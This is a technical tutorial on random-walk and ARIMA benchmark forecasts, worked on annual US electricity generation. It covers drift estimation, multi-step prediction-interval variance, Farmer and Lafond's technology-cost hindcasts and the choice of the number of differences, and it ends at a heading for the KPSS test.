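# Random-Walk and ARIMA Benchmark Forecasts: Specification, Automatic Order Selection and Multi-Step Prediction Intervals

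## What a benchmark forecast is and what it has to deliver

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity over time, usually at equal intervals, such as a country's yearly electricity output or a share index's daily close. The simplest ways to forecast a series use only its own past, and two of them have become the usual benchmarks for more elaborate methods. A benchmark is a simple, reproducible forecast against which people measure the accuracy of another. The random walk takes the latest value as the forecast for every later period, sometimes adding a constant amount per period. The ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) model builds its forecast from several past values and past errors.

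A model's average error can't show whether its forecasts are good unless it is compared with the error of a benchmark. Annual US net electricity generation is an example. The series has 55 values, rising from 296.1 billion kilowatt-hours in 1949 to 3,848.0 billion in 2003. *Automatic Time Series Forecasting* (Hyndman and Khandakar, 2008) uses it as one of four worked examples, and the series' documentation page, *Annual US net electricity generation (billion kwh) for 1949-2003*, gives a 2008 textbook on exponential smoothing as the source. Suppose a model's one-year-ahead forecasts of this series miss by 5% on average. From 1950 to 1959, copying the previous year's figure would have missed by 8.4%, so the model would have been a clear improvement. From 1994 to 2003, copying missed by only 2.2%, so the model's average error would have been more than twice as large.

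Forecasters call the copying rule the naive forecast (also the no-change or persistence forecast), and sophisticated models can fail to beat it. Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, trained linear regressions and neural networks to forecast the next day's close of the S&P 500, the US share index, and tested them on 966 trading days between September 2021 and July 2025. Their best LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences, missed by 0.843% on average over 30 training runs, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.997 with the actual closes. Repeating the last close gave the same correlation and a smaller average miss, 0.817%. No model in the study beat the naive rule on average. The gaps are small, and when Sitaula and Opitz averaged ten LSTMs and ran a formal test, they found that the difference from the naive rule could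 be due to chance (p = 0.18). The networks may therefore be no worse than the naive rule, but the study gives no reason to think they are better.

*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022), a tutorial for machine-learning practitioners, gives a theoretical reason to expect results like this. If each value of a series equals the previous value plus an unpredictable error with mean zero, the last value is the best possible forecast, and a model that beats it on some test has been lucky. Anyone who tries enough models is likely to find one that does. Gogas (2026), in *4Cast Lab*, simulated random walks, fitted ten models to each and compared different ways of reporting the results. Reporting the best of the ten on the test data produced a false success in 32% of the simulated data sets, and a high R² (the share of variation a model accounts for) in over 90%. A stricter protocol, which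 chose one model before touching the test data and then required it to beat a naive benchmark in a formal test, reduced false successes to between 0 and 1%. Gogas also found that this protocol misses some real improvements.

Ordinary business forecasts have the same problem. *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple methods, cites Morlidge's finding that across several businesses half of the forecasts were no more accurate than a no-change forecast. Researchers also use benchmarks to test foundation models, which are large networks that developers train on many series in advance and then apply to new ones without refitting. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) notes that two common test suites for these models, GIFT-Eval and fev-bench, include an automatically chosen ARIMA model among their baselines. In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, Hyndman (2026) endorses a critique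 by Christoph Bergmeir, who found that papers on these models often implement the statistical benchmarks poorly, pick them selectively or leave them out. A forecaster who wants a fair comparison has to know how to build the benchmark properly.

### The terms, worked on one series

The forecast origin is the last observation available when the forecast is made. The horizon, h, is the number of periods from the origin to the period being forecast. If the origin is 2000, a forecast for 2003 has a horizon of 3.

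A residual is the actual value minus the fitted value for a period used to fit the model. Under the naive rule, the fitted value for 2003 is the 2002 figure, 3,858.5. The actual value was 3,848.0, so the residual is −10.5. Duke University's *Simple forecasting models*, a set of teaching notes, distinguishes residuals from errors on data that the analyst held back. A model can fit some of the noise in its own data, and its residuals will then understate its future errors. In the notes' example, a random walk with drift is fitted to the first 80 of 100 observations and tested on the last 20. The mean squared error rose from 0.89 on the fitting data to 1.02 on the held-back data, about what one would hope for, but the average percentage error fell from 3.86% to 2.26%. The series was higher in the later period, so larger errors were smaller percentages of the actual values, even though the forecasts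 had not improved.

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed a measure without that defect, the mean absolute scaled error or MASE. (Percentage errors also become infinite when an actual value is zero, which happens often enough in sales data.) MASE is the average absolute forecast error divided by the average absolute error that the one-step naive forecast makes within the fitting data. For the electricity series up to 2000, that divisor is 70.8, the average size of a yearly change in either direction. From the origin 2000 the naive forecast for each of the next three years is 3,802.1:

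| Year | Actual | Naive forecast | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 3,736.6 | 3,802.1 | 65.5 |
| 2002 | 3,858.5 | 3,802.1 | 56.4 |
| 2003 | 3,848.0 | 3,802.1 | 45.9 |

The errors average 55.9, so the MASE is 55.9 / 70.8 = 0.79. A value of 2 would mean errors about twice the size of the naive one-step errors in the fitting data. The divisor is always a one-step error, so a forecast several years ahead should be compared with the naive forecast's MASE over the same periods rather than with 1. For example, the naive forecast made in 1998 for the five years to 2003 has a MASE of 2.4, so a rival with a MASE of 1.8 over those years would have beaten it comfortably.

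White noise is a series of uncorrelated errors with mean zero and constant variance. Tossing a fair coin and writing +1 for heads and −1 for tails produces white noise, since the mean is zero, the variance is one, and the last toss doesn't help predict the next. Forecasters want residuals like these because a better model could have used any remaining pattern. The naive residuals for US electricity are not white noise, since they average +65.8 because generation rose in 51 of the 54 years.

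The statistical behaviour of a stationary series does not change over time. Electricity generation is far from stationary, averaging 477 over the first ten years and 3,610 over the last ten. The standard remedy is differencing, which replaces the values with their period-to-period changes. The first three values, 296.1, 334.1 and 375.3, become 38.0 and 41.2, and a second round of differencing leaves 3.2. The number of rounds is called d. After one round the electricity series is far steadier, with an average change of 41.7 over the first ten years and 65.1 over the last ten. It is still not perfectly stationary, since the early changes all lie between 14 and 74 and the late ones range from −66 to 128.

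### A point forecast, a variance and an interval

At every horizon, a benchmark has to supply a point forecast, the variance of its error, and a prediction interval, which is a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability. Many comparisons cover only the point forecast, but anyone deciding how much generating capacity to build also needs to know how far off that forecast might be.

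*Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity* (2025) gives the point forecast, variance and 95% interval for the naive rule. The point forecast is the last observed value at every horizon. Each period ahead adds an independent error with variance σ², so the forecast variance h periods ahead is hσ². If the errors are normally distributed, the 95% interval is the last observed value ± 1.96√(hσ²).

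For the electricity series, the naive residuals have a root mean square of about 83, which can serve as an estimate of σ. The forecast from 2003 is then 3,848 ± 162 for 2004 and 3,848 ± 325 for 2007. The 2007 interval is twice as wide because the width grows with the square root of the horizon, which is four years. Both intervals are centred on 3,848, which is implausible for a series that rises nearly every year, and adding a drift term is the obvious fix. Once the forecaster has the variance and has assumed a distribution for the errors, calculating an 80% or 99% interval takes one more multiplication.

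A prediction interval is for a future value, while a confidence interval is for a parameter, a fixed quantity that nobody observes directly, such as the long-run average yearly rise in generation. Duke University's notes and plenty of software call prediction intervals "confidence intervals". The 54 yearly changes have a mean of 65.8 and a standard deviation of 50.8. If they are treated as independent and roughly normal, the 95% confidence interval for the average rise runs from about 52 to 79. The 95% prediction interval for the rise in one particular year, taking the average as known, runs from about −34 to 165, which is more than seven times as wide. Four times as much data would halve the width of the confidence interval but barely change the prediction interval, because single years would vary as much as before. The rise in most single years would fall outside the confidence interval,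 so it is too narrow for planning capacity.

Coverage is the share of actual outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. Of the 54 changes, 51 lie between −34 and 165 (the exceptions are 1982, 1989 and 2001), so coverage is 94%, against a stated 95%. This close match is weak evidence that the intervals are accurate, because the same 54 changes determined the width of the range, and a proper test would use outcomes from after the forecast origin.

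### From manual to automatic ARIMA

George Box and Gwilym Jenkins popularised ARIMA modelling with their 1970 book *Time Series Analysis: Forecasting and Control*, which set out a procedure for choosing a model by hand. The analyst plotted the series and its correlations with its own past, judged from the patterns how many differences, lagged values and lagged errors to include, estimated the model, and started again if the residuals did not look like white noise. Two competent analysts could choose different models, and Hyndman and Khandakar write that a common obstacle to using ARIMA was that people considered the choice of orders subjective and difficult. Hannan and Rissanen published a method for automating the choice for stationary series in 1982, Gómez extended it to seasonal series in 1998, and commercial packages such as Forecast Pro had their own algorithms. Hyndman and Khandakar's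 algorithm, which chooses the differences with statistical tests and the remaining orders with an information criterion, became part of the free *forecast* package for the programming language R. The package is still in use, and Hyndman announced version 9, its first major release in nearly nine years, on his blog *Hyndsight* in January 2026. In *Forecasting in social settings* (2020), Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos credit better identification algorithms, including Hyndman and Khandakar's, with making ARIMA competitive after simpler methods had beaten it in the early forecasting competitions. Hyndman is an author of both the algorithm and the review, so the competition results are better evidence.

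### The order of work

Even with automated tools, it makes sense to do the work in the same order as before. The forecaster starts with the random walk, which takes minutes to fit. Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos point out in *Some simple forecasting methods*, a section of their forecasting textbook, that a simple method is sometimes the best one available. The ARIMA family comes next. It includes the random walk as a special case, so the forecaster is adding terms to a model that has already been fitted. The number of differences is chosen before the number of lagged values and errors, because the usual criterion for comparing models does not work across different amounts of differencing. Once the model is fully specified, the forecaster can use its one-step variance to calculate intervals for longer horizons. These intervals need to be checked against outcomes not used in the fitting,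 and often need to be widened. Comparison with other methods comes last, once the benchmark's intervals are as trustworthy as its point forecasts.

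## Fitting a random walk, with and without drift

The naive forecast keeps US electricity generation at its 2003 level of 3,848 billion kilowatt-hours in every later year. A random walk with drift lets the forecast rise by adding a constant to each step:

y_t = c + y_{t−1} + e_t

Here y_t is the value in period t, c is the drift, and e_t is white noise with variance σ². Setting c to zero gives the random walk without drift. In both versions shocks are permanent. An e_t of 50 in one year raises generation by 50 in that year and every later year, which is why distant forecasts are so uncertain.

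### Estimating the drift

Subtracting y_{t−1} from both sides leaves y_t − y_{t−1} = c + e_t. The yearly changes are a constant plus noise, so the obvious estimate of the constant is their average. A series of T observations has T − 1 changes, and in their sum every value except the first and the last cancels:

(y_2 − y_1) + (y_3 − y_2) + … + (y_T − y_{T−1}) = y_T − y_1

The estimated drift is ĉ = (y_T − y_1)/(T − 1), and the forecast h periods ahead is y_T + hĉ. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos describe this in *Some simple forecasting methods* as drawing a line between the first and last observations and extending it. For the 55 electricity values in Hyndman and Khandakar, the drift is (3,848.0 − 296.1)/54 = 65.8 a year, and the forecast for 2013, ten years ahead, is 3,848.0 + 657.8, or about 4,506.

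The 53 values in between have no effect on this forecast. An unusual last value distorts it far more than an unusual first value, because the last value is the starting point and also affects the slope. If an unusual year had made the 2003 figure 100 too low, the 2013 forecast would be about 119 too low, 100 from the starting point and 19 from ten years of a slightly flatter slope. The same error in the 1949 figure would make the forecast only about 19 too high.

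Drift estimates from shorter histories depend more on the starting year. Generation rose by 259.9 in 1989, the largest change in the series. Starting the data in 1988 includes that jump and gives a drift of 76.0, while starting in 1989 gives 62.9, and the resulting forecasts for 2013 differ by 131. Nau (2014), in *Notes on the random walk model*, warns that the estimate is very sensitive to how much history the forecaster uses. A simple check is to recompute it from several starting years. Starting in 1949, 1959, 1969, 1979 and 1989 gives drifts between 62.9 and 71.2, which is reasonably stable for a series that grew thirteenfold.

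### When to include drift

One test is to divide the estimated drift by its standard error, σ/√(T − 1). For electricity the standard error is 50.8/√54 = 6.9, so the drift is 9.5 standard errors from zero and clearly belongs in the model. Nau found the opposite for 2,669 daily values of the dollar–euro exchange rate from 1999 to 2009. The average daily change was 0.0000887 and the standard deviation was 0.00775, so the drift was only 0.6 standard errors from zero, and Nau set it to zero for a four-week forecast.

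Drift also matters more at longer horizons. Leaving out a drift of c causes an error of hc at horizon h, while the typical size of the accumulated shocks, σ√h, grows more slowly. The two are equal when h = (σ/c)². For electricity that is 0.6 years, so even a one-year forecast should include the drift. For the exchange rate it is about 7,600 trading days, or some thirty years, so including the drift makes almost no difference to a four-week forecast.

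Neither calculation shows that the drift will continue. Nau makes this point about the exchange rate, whose future direction depends partly on policy. It also applies to electricity, even though the drift in that series is very significant over 54 years.

### When to work in logarithms

In the model above, the typical size of the changes is constant. In many series, though, changes grow in proportion to the level, and the forecaster can then fit the same model to the logarithm of the series. The drift becomes roughly a percentage growth rate. Nau's example is the S&P 500 from 1950 to 2009. Monthly changes in index points became much larger as the index rose, but changes in its logarithm stayed about the same size, with a mean of 0.57% and a standard deviation of 4.2%.

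The logarithmic version fits electricity generation badly, even though the series grew so much. The growth rate averaged 9.2% a year from 1949 to 1959 and only 1.9% from 1993 to 2003. Fitting the drift to the logarithms averages over this decline and gives 4.9% a year for the whole period, which makes the forecast for 2013 6,187 instead of 4,506. Annual rises in kilowatt-hours have been much steadier, so the original units are the better choice. The choice of scale changes this forecast far more than any of the refinements to the variance below, so it is worth plotting the annual changes on both scales before fitting anything.

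If logarithms suit the series, the forecaster calculates the interval on the logarithmic scale and then applies the exponential function to its two ends. The interval keeps its stated probability but extends further above the forecast than below it. Applying the exponential function to the point forecast gives the median of the future value, and the mean is higher. *The forecasters' toolbox*, a set of university slides based on Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook, approximates the mean by multiplying the median by 1 + V/2, where V is the forecast variance in logarithms. In R's forecast package, the option lambda = 0 takes logarithms and biasadj = TRUE switches the forecasts from medians to means. Means are better for adding up forecasts across regions, because the sum of the regional medians is generally not the median of the total.

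### The variance h steps ahead

Suppose the model is correct. The value h periods after the last observation is then

y_{T+h} = y_T + hc + (e_{T+1} + … + e_{T+h})

The forecast is y_T + hĉ, so subtracting it from the actual value leaves the forecast error:

error = h(c − ĉ) + (e_{T+1} + … + e_{T+h})

The bracket on the right contains h uncorrelated future shocks, which contribute hσ², the same variance as for the naive forecast.

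The other part comes from estimating the drift. Each past change is c plus a shock, so the average of T − 1 changes differs from c by the average of T − 1 past shocks, which has variance σ²/(T − 1). The h-step forecast adds the estimated drift h times, which multiplies this error by h and its variance by h², giving h²σ²/(T − 1).

Past shocks are uncorrelated with future ones, so the two variances add:

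V_h = hσ² + h²σ²/(T − 1) = σ²h(1 + h/(T − 1))

The drift term is small at first but grows with the square of the horizon h. It equals the shock term at h = T − 1, when the horizon is as long as the history.

Some textbook versions use h/T instead of h/(T − 1). Examples are *Prediction intervals*, from an online edition of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook, and the slides of *The forecasters' toolbox*. The derivation gives T − 1 because the average is taken over T − 1 changes. The ten-year standard errors from the two versions differ by about 0.3 for electricity, and would differ by about 6% with only six observations.

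The forecaster estimates the last quantity, σ, with the standard deviation of the yearly changes, which is 50.8 for electricity. The divisor is 53, one less than the number of changes, because the mean is itself an estimate.

| Horizon | Forecast | Standard error, shocks only | Standard error with drift uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (2004) | 3,914 | 50.8 | 51.3 |
| 10 years (2013) | 4,506 | 160.7 | 175.0 |
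| 25 years (2028) | 5,492 | 254.1 | 307.4 |

The 95% interval for 2013 is 4,506 ± 343, or 4,163 to 4,849. Ignoring the uncertainty in the estimated drift would give ± 315, which is 8% too narrow, and at 25 years the interval would be 17% too narrow. Because σ is also estimated, the exact multiplier comes from Student's t distribution with T − 2 degrees of freedom. With 55 observations it is 2.01 instead of 1.96, a difference that hardly matters here but would with ten observations.

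The estimate of σ also depends on the choice of history. Without the 1989 jump, the estimate would be 43.5; including it makes every interval about 17% wider. In the exchange-rate example, Nau first estimated daily volatility from all ten years, which gave a four-week interval of 1.350 to 1.486. Using only data from January 2008 onwards, which included the financial crisis, gave a wider interval of 1.306 to 1.530.

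### Getting the right interval from R

Two functions in the forecast package fit this model and return the same point forecasts but different prediction intervals. The call `rwf(y, drift = TRUE)` includes the drift term in the variance, while `Arima(y, order = c(0,1,0), include.drift = TRUE)` leaves it out. The ARIMA order (0,1,0) means one round of differencing with no lagged values or lagged errors, which is a random walk.

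The package's documentation mentions this, and Hyndman demonstrates it in his Hyndsight post *Prediction intervals too narrow* with 50 simulated observations and forecasts up to 40 steps ahead. By the formula, the rwf() interval is 35% wider than the Arima() interval at the last step. Hyndman notes that the random walk with drift, unlike most ARIMA models, has a simple formula that accounts for parameter uncertainty. The RW() function in the fable package also allows for uncertainty in the drift, according to the package's *Random walk models* page.

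The software version also matters slightly. According to the forecast package's change log, random-walk forecasts switched to an unbiased estimate of σ² in version 8.18. For electricity, dividing the sum of squared deviations by 54 instead of 53 would lower the estimated σ only from 50.8 to 50.4. With five changes, dividing by five instead of four would make the intervals about a tenth too narrow. A published benchmark should therefore name the function and the version.

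### How a straight-line trend differs

A regression on time, y_t = a + bt + e_t, also produces a rising straight line of forecasts, but it differs from the drift model in how shocks behave, although people often treat the two as interchangeable. In the regression a shock lasts for one period and the series then returns to the line, whereas in the drift model shocks accumulate. *The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals*, a teaching note, takes the parameters as known and derives a forecast-error variance of σ² at every horizon for the trend line and hσ² at horizon h for the random walk. It adds that most economists find the trend line's intervals too optimistic.

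Estimating the line adds a little to the trend model's variance, but only a little. A least-squares line through the electricity data has a slope of 70.2 a year and a residual standard deviation of 101.7:

| Horizon | Drift forecast | Standard error | Trend-line forecast | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3,914 | 51 | 3,939 | 105 |
| 10 years | 4,506 | 175 | 4,571 | 108 |
| 25 years | 5,492 | 307 | 5,624 | 112 |

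The trend line's prediction interval is wider than the random walk's for next year and much narrower for 2028. That narrower interval depends on the residuals being white noise, and they plainly aren't. Generation was below the fitted line in every year from 1957 to 1971 and again from 1981 to 1988. Deviations that last fifteen years look much more like accumulated shocks than independent ones.

Later data allow a rough check of these forecasts. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) puts utility-scale net generation in 2025 at about 4,429 billion kilowatt-hours. From the origin 2003, the drift model's forecast for 2025 is 5,295 with a standard error of 283, which is 866, or 3.1 standard errors, too high. The trend line's forecast is 5,413 with a standard error of 111, which is 8.9 standard errors too high. The logarithmic random walk did worst, with a forecast of 10,940. The naive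 forecast of 3,848 came closest, and its 95% interval of 3,086 to 4,610 contained the outcome.

The reason is that growth nearly stopped. EIA's *U.S. electricity generation in 2025 hit a record, again* (2026) describes generation as relatively flat from the mid-2000s to the early 2020s. The average rise from 2003 to 2025 was 26 a year, well under half the earlier drift. The variance formula accounts for error in estimating a constant drift, but not for changes in the drift. Still, this is one outcome for one series, and judging a variance formula takes many forecasts.

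### Farmer and Lafond's test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress*, ran such a test on the costs of technologies from transistors and solar panels to industrial chemicals and milk. They fitted a random walk with drift to the logarithm of each cost, which turns Moore's law (the steady exponential improvement best known from computer chips) into a statistical model. Of 66 technologies, they kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They credit Sampson with deriving the variance formula in 1991.

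They used hindcasting, which means making forecasts from past dates with only the data available then. At each date they estimated the drift and σ from the five most recent yearly changes and forecast every later year in the series. This produced 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for horizons of up to 20 years. They divided each error by that technology's estimated σ before pooling the errors, because volatile technologies have larger errors than stable ones.

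Five changes is very little data, and Farmer and Lafond chose it mainly to get many forecasts to test. It also makes the test a demanding one for the drift term. With a window of m changes, the expected squared error after this division is

((m − 1)/(m − 3)) × h(1 + h/m)

The first factor comes from having to estimate σ, and it equals 2 when m = 5. The formula gives an average squared error of 2.4 at one year, 60 at ten years and 200 at twenty. Shocks alone would give 40 at twenty years, so four-fifths of the predicted error there comes from the badly estimated drift.

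The pooled errors grew with the horizon almost exactly as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

To account for this, Farmer and Lafond added a moving-average term, which lets part of one year's shock carry over into the next year's change:

y_t − y_{t−1} = c + v_t + θv_{t−1}

Here v_t is white noise and θ measures the carry-over. A single yearly change has variance (1 + θ²) times that of v_t. But each shock moves the level by its full size when it arrives and by θ times that size a year later, so over long horizons the variance grows each year by (1 + θ)² times that of v_t. The ψ-weights of an ARIMA model extend this calculation to more complicated carry-over. A forecaster who multiplies the variance of yearly changes by the horizon will underestimate the variance at longer horizons whenever θ is positive. With θ = 0.63, the value that best matched the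 pooled errors, the ratio (1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²) is 1.9, which accounts for almost all of the missing factor of two.

A positive θ is plausible because many of the cost figures are yearly averages, and averaging a random walk within each year creates correlation between successive yearly changes. But Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to fit the errors, so the model was almost certain to match the errors' overall size. The better evidence is that this one value fitted horizons from one to twenty years, and that the pooled errors followed the predicted Student's t distribution closely enough to pass a test based on simulated copies of the data set (p-values of 0.16 to 0.21).

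When Farmer and Lafond instead estimated θ separately for each technology and averaged the results, they got about 0.25, and the same test rejected that value. Series this short give poor estimates of θ, which may explain the gap between 0.25 and 0.63, but the higher value could also be making up for something the model lacks, such as a drift that changes over time. They say they cannot tell whether the model is correctly specified. They also selected the 53 technologies using each complete series, including the years they went on to forecast. A forecaster working at the time would not have known which costs would keep falling, so the results may somewhat overstate the method's accuracy.

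Other checks supported the simple model. Errors shrank roughly as the formula predicts when the window grew from 4 to 16 changes, which favours using all the available history for these series. The forecasts had no significant bias at horizons up to 11 years, although costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast at longer horizons. Including the moving-average term in the point forecasts improved accuracy by only a few percent, so Farmer and Lafond kept the plain drift forecast and used θ only to set the width of the intervals. They also report that the random walk was more accurate on average than a trend line, especially at short horizons.

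Their forecast for solar panels shows how much the extra variance can matter. The logarithm of the price had fallen by an average of 0.10 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.15 over 33 yearly changes. They put the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. Recalculating with these rounded inputs gives 0.3% if accumulated shocks are the only source of error. Including uncertainty about the drift raises this to 1.3%, and also including the moving-average term raises it to 5%. The point forecast is the same in all three cases.

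A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017), used this error formula as the benchmark for Wright's law, under which costs fall with cumulative production instead of with time. The production data helped only slightly. For a given technology, the two methods' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size.

There is less reason to add a moving-average term for the electricity series. The correlation between one year's change and the next is 0.12, which is within the range of about −0.27 to 0.27 expected for white noise of this length. The data make a θ of 0.63 unlikely, since it would imply a correlation of 0.45, but 54 changes are too few to rule out a θ of 0.25, which would imply 0.24.

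## Specifying an ARIMA model and choosing the number of differences

The random walk with drift treats each year's change as a constant plus noise. That works for US electricity generation, where successive changes have a correlation of only 0.12. In many other series, one change helps to predict the next, and ARIMA models add terms that use this relationship. Their three components are lagged values, lagged errors and differencing.

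### The parts of the model

An autoregressive term makes each value depend on an earlier one. With a single lag, the model is

y_t = c + φy_{t−1} + e_t

where e_t is white noise. If φ is 0.5, half of any departure from the mean is left after one period and a quarter after two. If φ is 1 nothing fades, and the model is a random walk with drift c. Two or more lags can also produce cycles. OTexts' *ARIMA models*, a chapter of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook, fits two lagged values and one lagged error to Egypt's exports as a share of GDP, and the chapter's formula puts the average cycle at about 18 years.

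A moving-average term, like the one Farmer and Lafond added for yearly changes in cost, makes each value depend on an earlier shock:

y_t = c + e_t + θe_{t−1}

The shock affects two periods and then disappears. Despite its name, the moving-average term has nothing to do with smoothing a series by averaging it. The shocks cannot be observed directly, so the software estimates them as residuals, working forward from the start of the series.

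An ARIMA(p,d,q) model differences the series d times and then applies p autoregressive and q moving-average terms to the result. If w_t is the differenced series,

w_t = c + φ_1w_{t−1} + … + φ_pw_{t−p} + e_t + θ_1e_{t−1} + … + θ_qe_{t−q}

The "integrated" in the name refers to adding the forecast changes back up to get forecasts of the original series.

Most books write this more compactly with the backshift operator B, which moves a series back one period: By_t = y_{t−1} and B²y_t = y_{t−2}. The change y_t − y_{t−1} is then (1 − B)y_t, and d rounds of differencing are (1 − B)^d y_t. The full model becomes

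(1 − φ_1B − … − φ_pB^p)(1 − B)^d y_t = c + (1 + θ_1B + … + θ_qB^q)e_t

The brackets multiply out like ordinary polynomials. R puts plus signs in front of the θs, while the lecture notes *25 Spring 439/639 TSA* (Kushnarev, 2025) use minus signs, so a coefficient of −0.3 in R is 0.3 in the notes.

### Two forecasts by hand

In an ARIMA(1,1,1) model with drift, let μ be the average change. The departure of each change from μ depends on the previous departure and the previous shock:

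(y_t − y_{t−1}) − μ = φ[(y_{t−1} − y_{t−2}) − μ] + e_t + θe_{t−1}

Moving everything except y_t to the right gives

y_t = c + (1 + φ)y_{t−1} − φy_{t−2} + e_t + θe_{t−1}, with c = μ(1 − φ)

To forecast, set future shocks to zero, use residuals for past shocks, and use earlier forecasts for values that are not yet known. For electricity, take φ = 0.5 and θ = −0.3, which are round numbers for illustration and not estimates. The average change of 65.8 gives c = 32.9. Running the equation through the data gives a residual of −80.5 for 2003, because the model expected a rise of 70.0 and generation fell by 10.5. The forecasts are

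2004: 32.9 + 1.5 × 3,848.0 − 0.5 × 3,858.5 − 0.3 × (−80.5) = 3,899.8

2005: 32.9 + 1.5 × 3,899.8 − 0.5 × 3,848.0 = 3,958.6

The moving-average term drops out of the second forecast because the 2004 shock is still in the future. The forecasts rise by 51.8, 58.8 and 62.3, and the increases approach 65.8. The forecasts eventually run parallel to those of the random walk with drift, about 28 below them.

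In Hyndman and Khandakar, the software selects an ARIMA(2,1,2) with drift for this series. Its forecasts rise unevenly at first, by 121 in 2004, 1 in 2005 and 127 in 2006, but its 2013 forecast of 4,529 is only 23 higher than that of the random walk with drift. The lagged terms affect the forecasts for the first few years, after which the differencing and the constant determine them almost entirely.

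The constant is easy to misread because the forecast and fable packages report different quantities. The forecast package reports μ, the average yearly rise, which is 66.2 in this model. The fable package reports c, which is μ(1 − φ_1 − φ_2) = 66.2 × (1 + 1.303 + 0.433), or about 181. Reading c as the yearly rise would nearly triple the estimated growth rate.

### Familiar models as special cases

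Without a constant, ARIMA(0,0,0) is white noise and ARIMA(0,1,0) is a random walk. ARIMA(0,1,0) with a constant is a random walk with drift.

ARIMA(0,1,1) without a constant is simple exponential smoothing, which adjusts each forecast by a fraction α of the latest error. The ARIMA forecast for the next period is y_t + θe_t, where e_t is the latest error. Since y_t is the old forecast plus e_t, the new forecast is the old one plus (1 + θ)e_t, so α = 1 + θ. The forecast moves by a fifth of each error if θ is −0.8, and by the whole error if θ is zero, which makes it the naive forecast.

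### Limits on the coefficients

The autoregressive part has to be stationary. With one lag, this requires −1 < φ_1 < 1. With two lags, the conditions are −1 < φ_2 < 1, φ_1 + φ_2 < 1 and φ_2 − φ_1 < 1. The electricity model, with φ_1 = −1.30 and φ_2 = −0.43, meets all three even though its φ_1 is outside the range allowed with one lag.

The moving-average part has to be invertible, meaning that the latest shock can be worked out from current and past observations with weights that shrink as they get older. For one lagged error and no constant,

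e_t = y_t − θy_{t−1} + θ²y_{t−2} − …

Invertibility requires θ to lie between −1 and 1. If θ were 2, an observation from ten years ago would get 1,024 times the weight of today's. More generally, when B is replaced with a number z in the autoregressive and moving-average polynomials, every root of each polynomial must be larger than 1 in absolute value.

Even a model that satisfies these conditions can be impossible to estimate. Suppose the differenced series follows (1 − φB)w_t = (1 + θB)e_t and θ = −φ. The two brackets cancel, leaving w_t = e_t. The model is therefore white noise both when φ = 0.5 and θ = −0.5 and when φ = 0.9 and θ = −0.9, so we can't distinguish these parameter values with any amount of data.

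Near-cancellation is more common and causes more trouble. Successive changes have a correlation of 0.05 when φ = 0.5 and θ = −0.45, and 0.06 when φ = 0.9 and θ = −0.85. Both correlations are well within the ±0.27 expected if the 54 changes were white noise. But a shock of 1 eventually raises the level by (1 + θ)/(1 − φ), which is 1.1 in the first model and 1.5 in the second, so the second model's prediction intervals at long horizons are about a third wider. When the fitted φ and θ are similar in size, opposite in sign and have large standard errors, refitting without both terms is worthwhile.

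### Seasonal orders

Monthly and quarterly series often need seasonal terms as well, written ARIMA(p,d,q)(P,D,Q)_m, where m is the number of periods in a year. D is the number of seasonal differences, such as this January minus last January, and P and Q are the numbers of lagged values and errors at multiples of m. OTexts recommends taking the seasonal difference first, since the result may be stationary without further differencing. Hyndman and Khandakar's original algorithm chose D with the Canova–Hansen test, which checks whether the seasonal pattern changes over time. According to documentation by Hyndman and Razbash, the algorithm now takes a seasonal difference by default when a measure of seasonal strength exceeds 0.64, a threshold they chose to minimise MASE on data from the M3 and M4 forecasting competitions. Annual electricity data have no seasonal pattern, so only d needs choosing.

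### How d and the constant fix the long-run forecast

The table shows the shape of the long-range forecasts for each combination. The last column applies the simplest model of each type, with no lagged terms, to electricity generation in 2013.

| d | Constant | Long-run forecast | Forecast for 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | Zero | 0 |
| 0 | Yes | The mean of the series | 1,972 |
| 1 | No | A flat line at a recent level | 3,848 |
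| 1 | Yes | A straight line whose slope is the average change | 4,506 |
| 2 | No | A straight line whose slope comes from the last few values | 3,743 |
| 2 | Yes | A quadratic curve | 3,693 |

Two of these models forecast straight lines but estimate the slope differently. With d = 1 and a constant, all 54 changes determine the slope. With d = 2 and no lagged terms, the slope is the last change, which was −10.5 in 2003. A year earlier, the same model would have had a slope of +121.9 and forecast 5,078 for 2012. Moving-average terms make the slope depend on more of the recent past, but it is still a local estimate.

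OTexts advises against a quadratic trend, and the automatic procedure in fable leaves out the constant whenever d is 2. Prediction intervals also widen faster as d increases. With d = 0 their width levels off, with d = 1 it keeps growing, and with d = 2 it grows so quickly that, according to the online course notes *ARIMA Models*, long-range forecasts become almost useless.

### Why AIC values cannot choose d

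The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and its corrected version, AICc, score a model by its likelihood, with a penalty for each parameter. The likelihood is the probability density that the fitted model assigns to the data. For the electricity series, the data are 55 levels when d = 0, 54 changes when d = 1, and 53 changes in the changes when d = 2. Because the data differ, AIC and AICc values are not comparable between models with different d.

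The first observation alone can make a large difference to a model's AIC. For a model with a constant mean of 1,972 and a standard deviation of 1,119, the 1949 value of 296.1 adds about 18 points. A random walk has no distribution for its starting value, so its AIC leaves out 1949. This gives the random walk a big advantage, since differences of only a few points often decide between models.

R's standard arima() function partly solves this by treating the values before the start of the data as having a mean of zero and a very large variance, which makes the likelihood computable for any d. But Hyndman and Khandakar found that choosing d by minimising this version of the AIC tends to give too many differences. Comparing forecast errors on held-back data avoids the problem, because the forecasts are all for the same outcomes in the same units. A short series may have too few such outcomes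 to settle the choice, so the software uses a statistical test instead.

### The KPSS test

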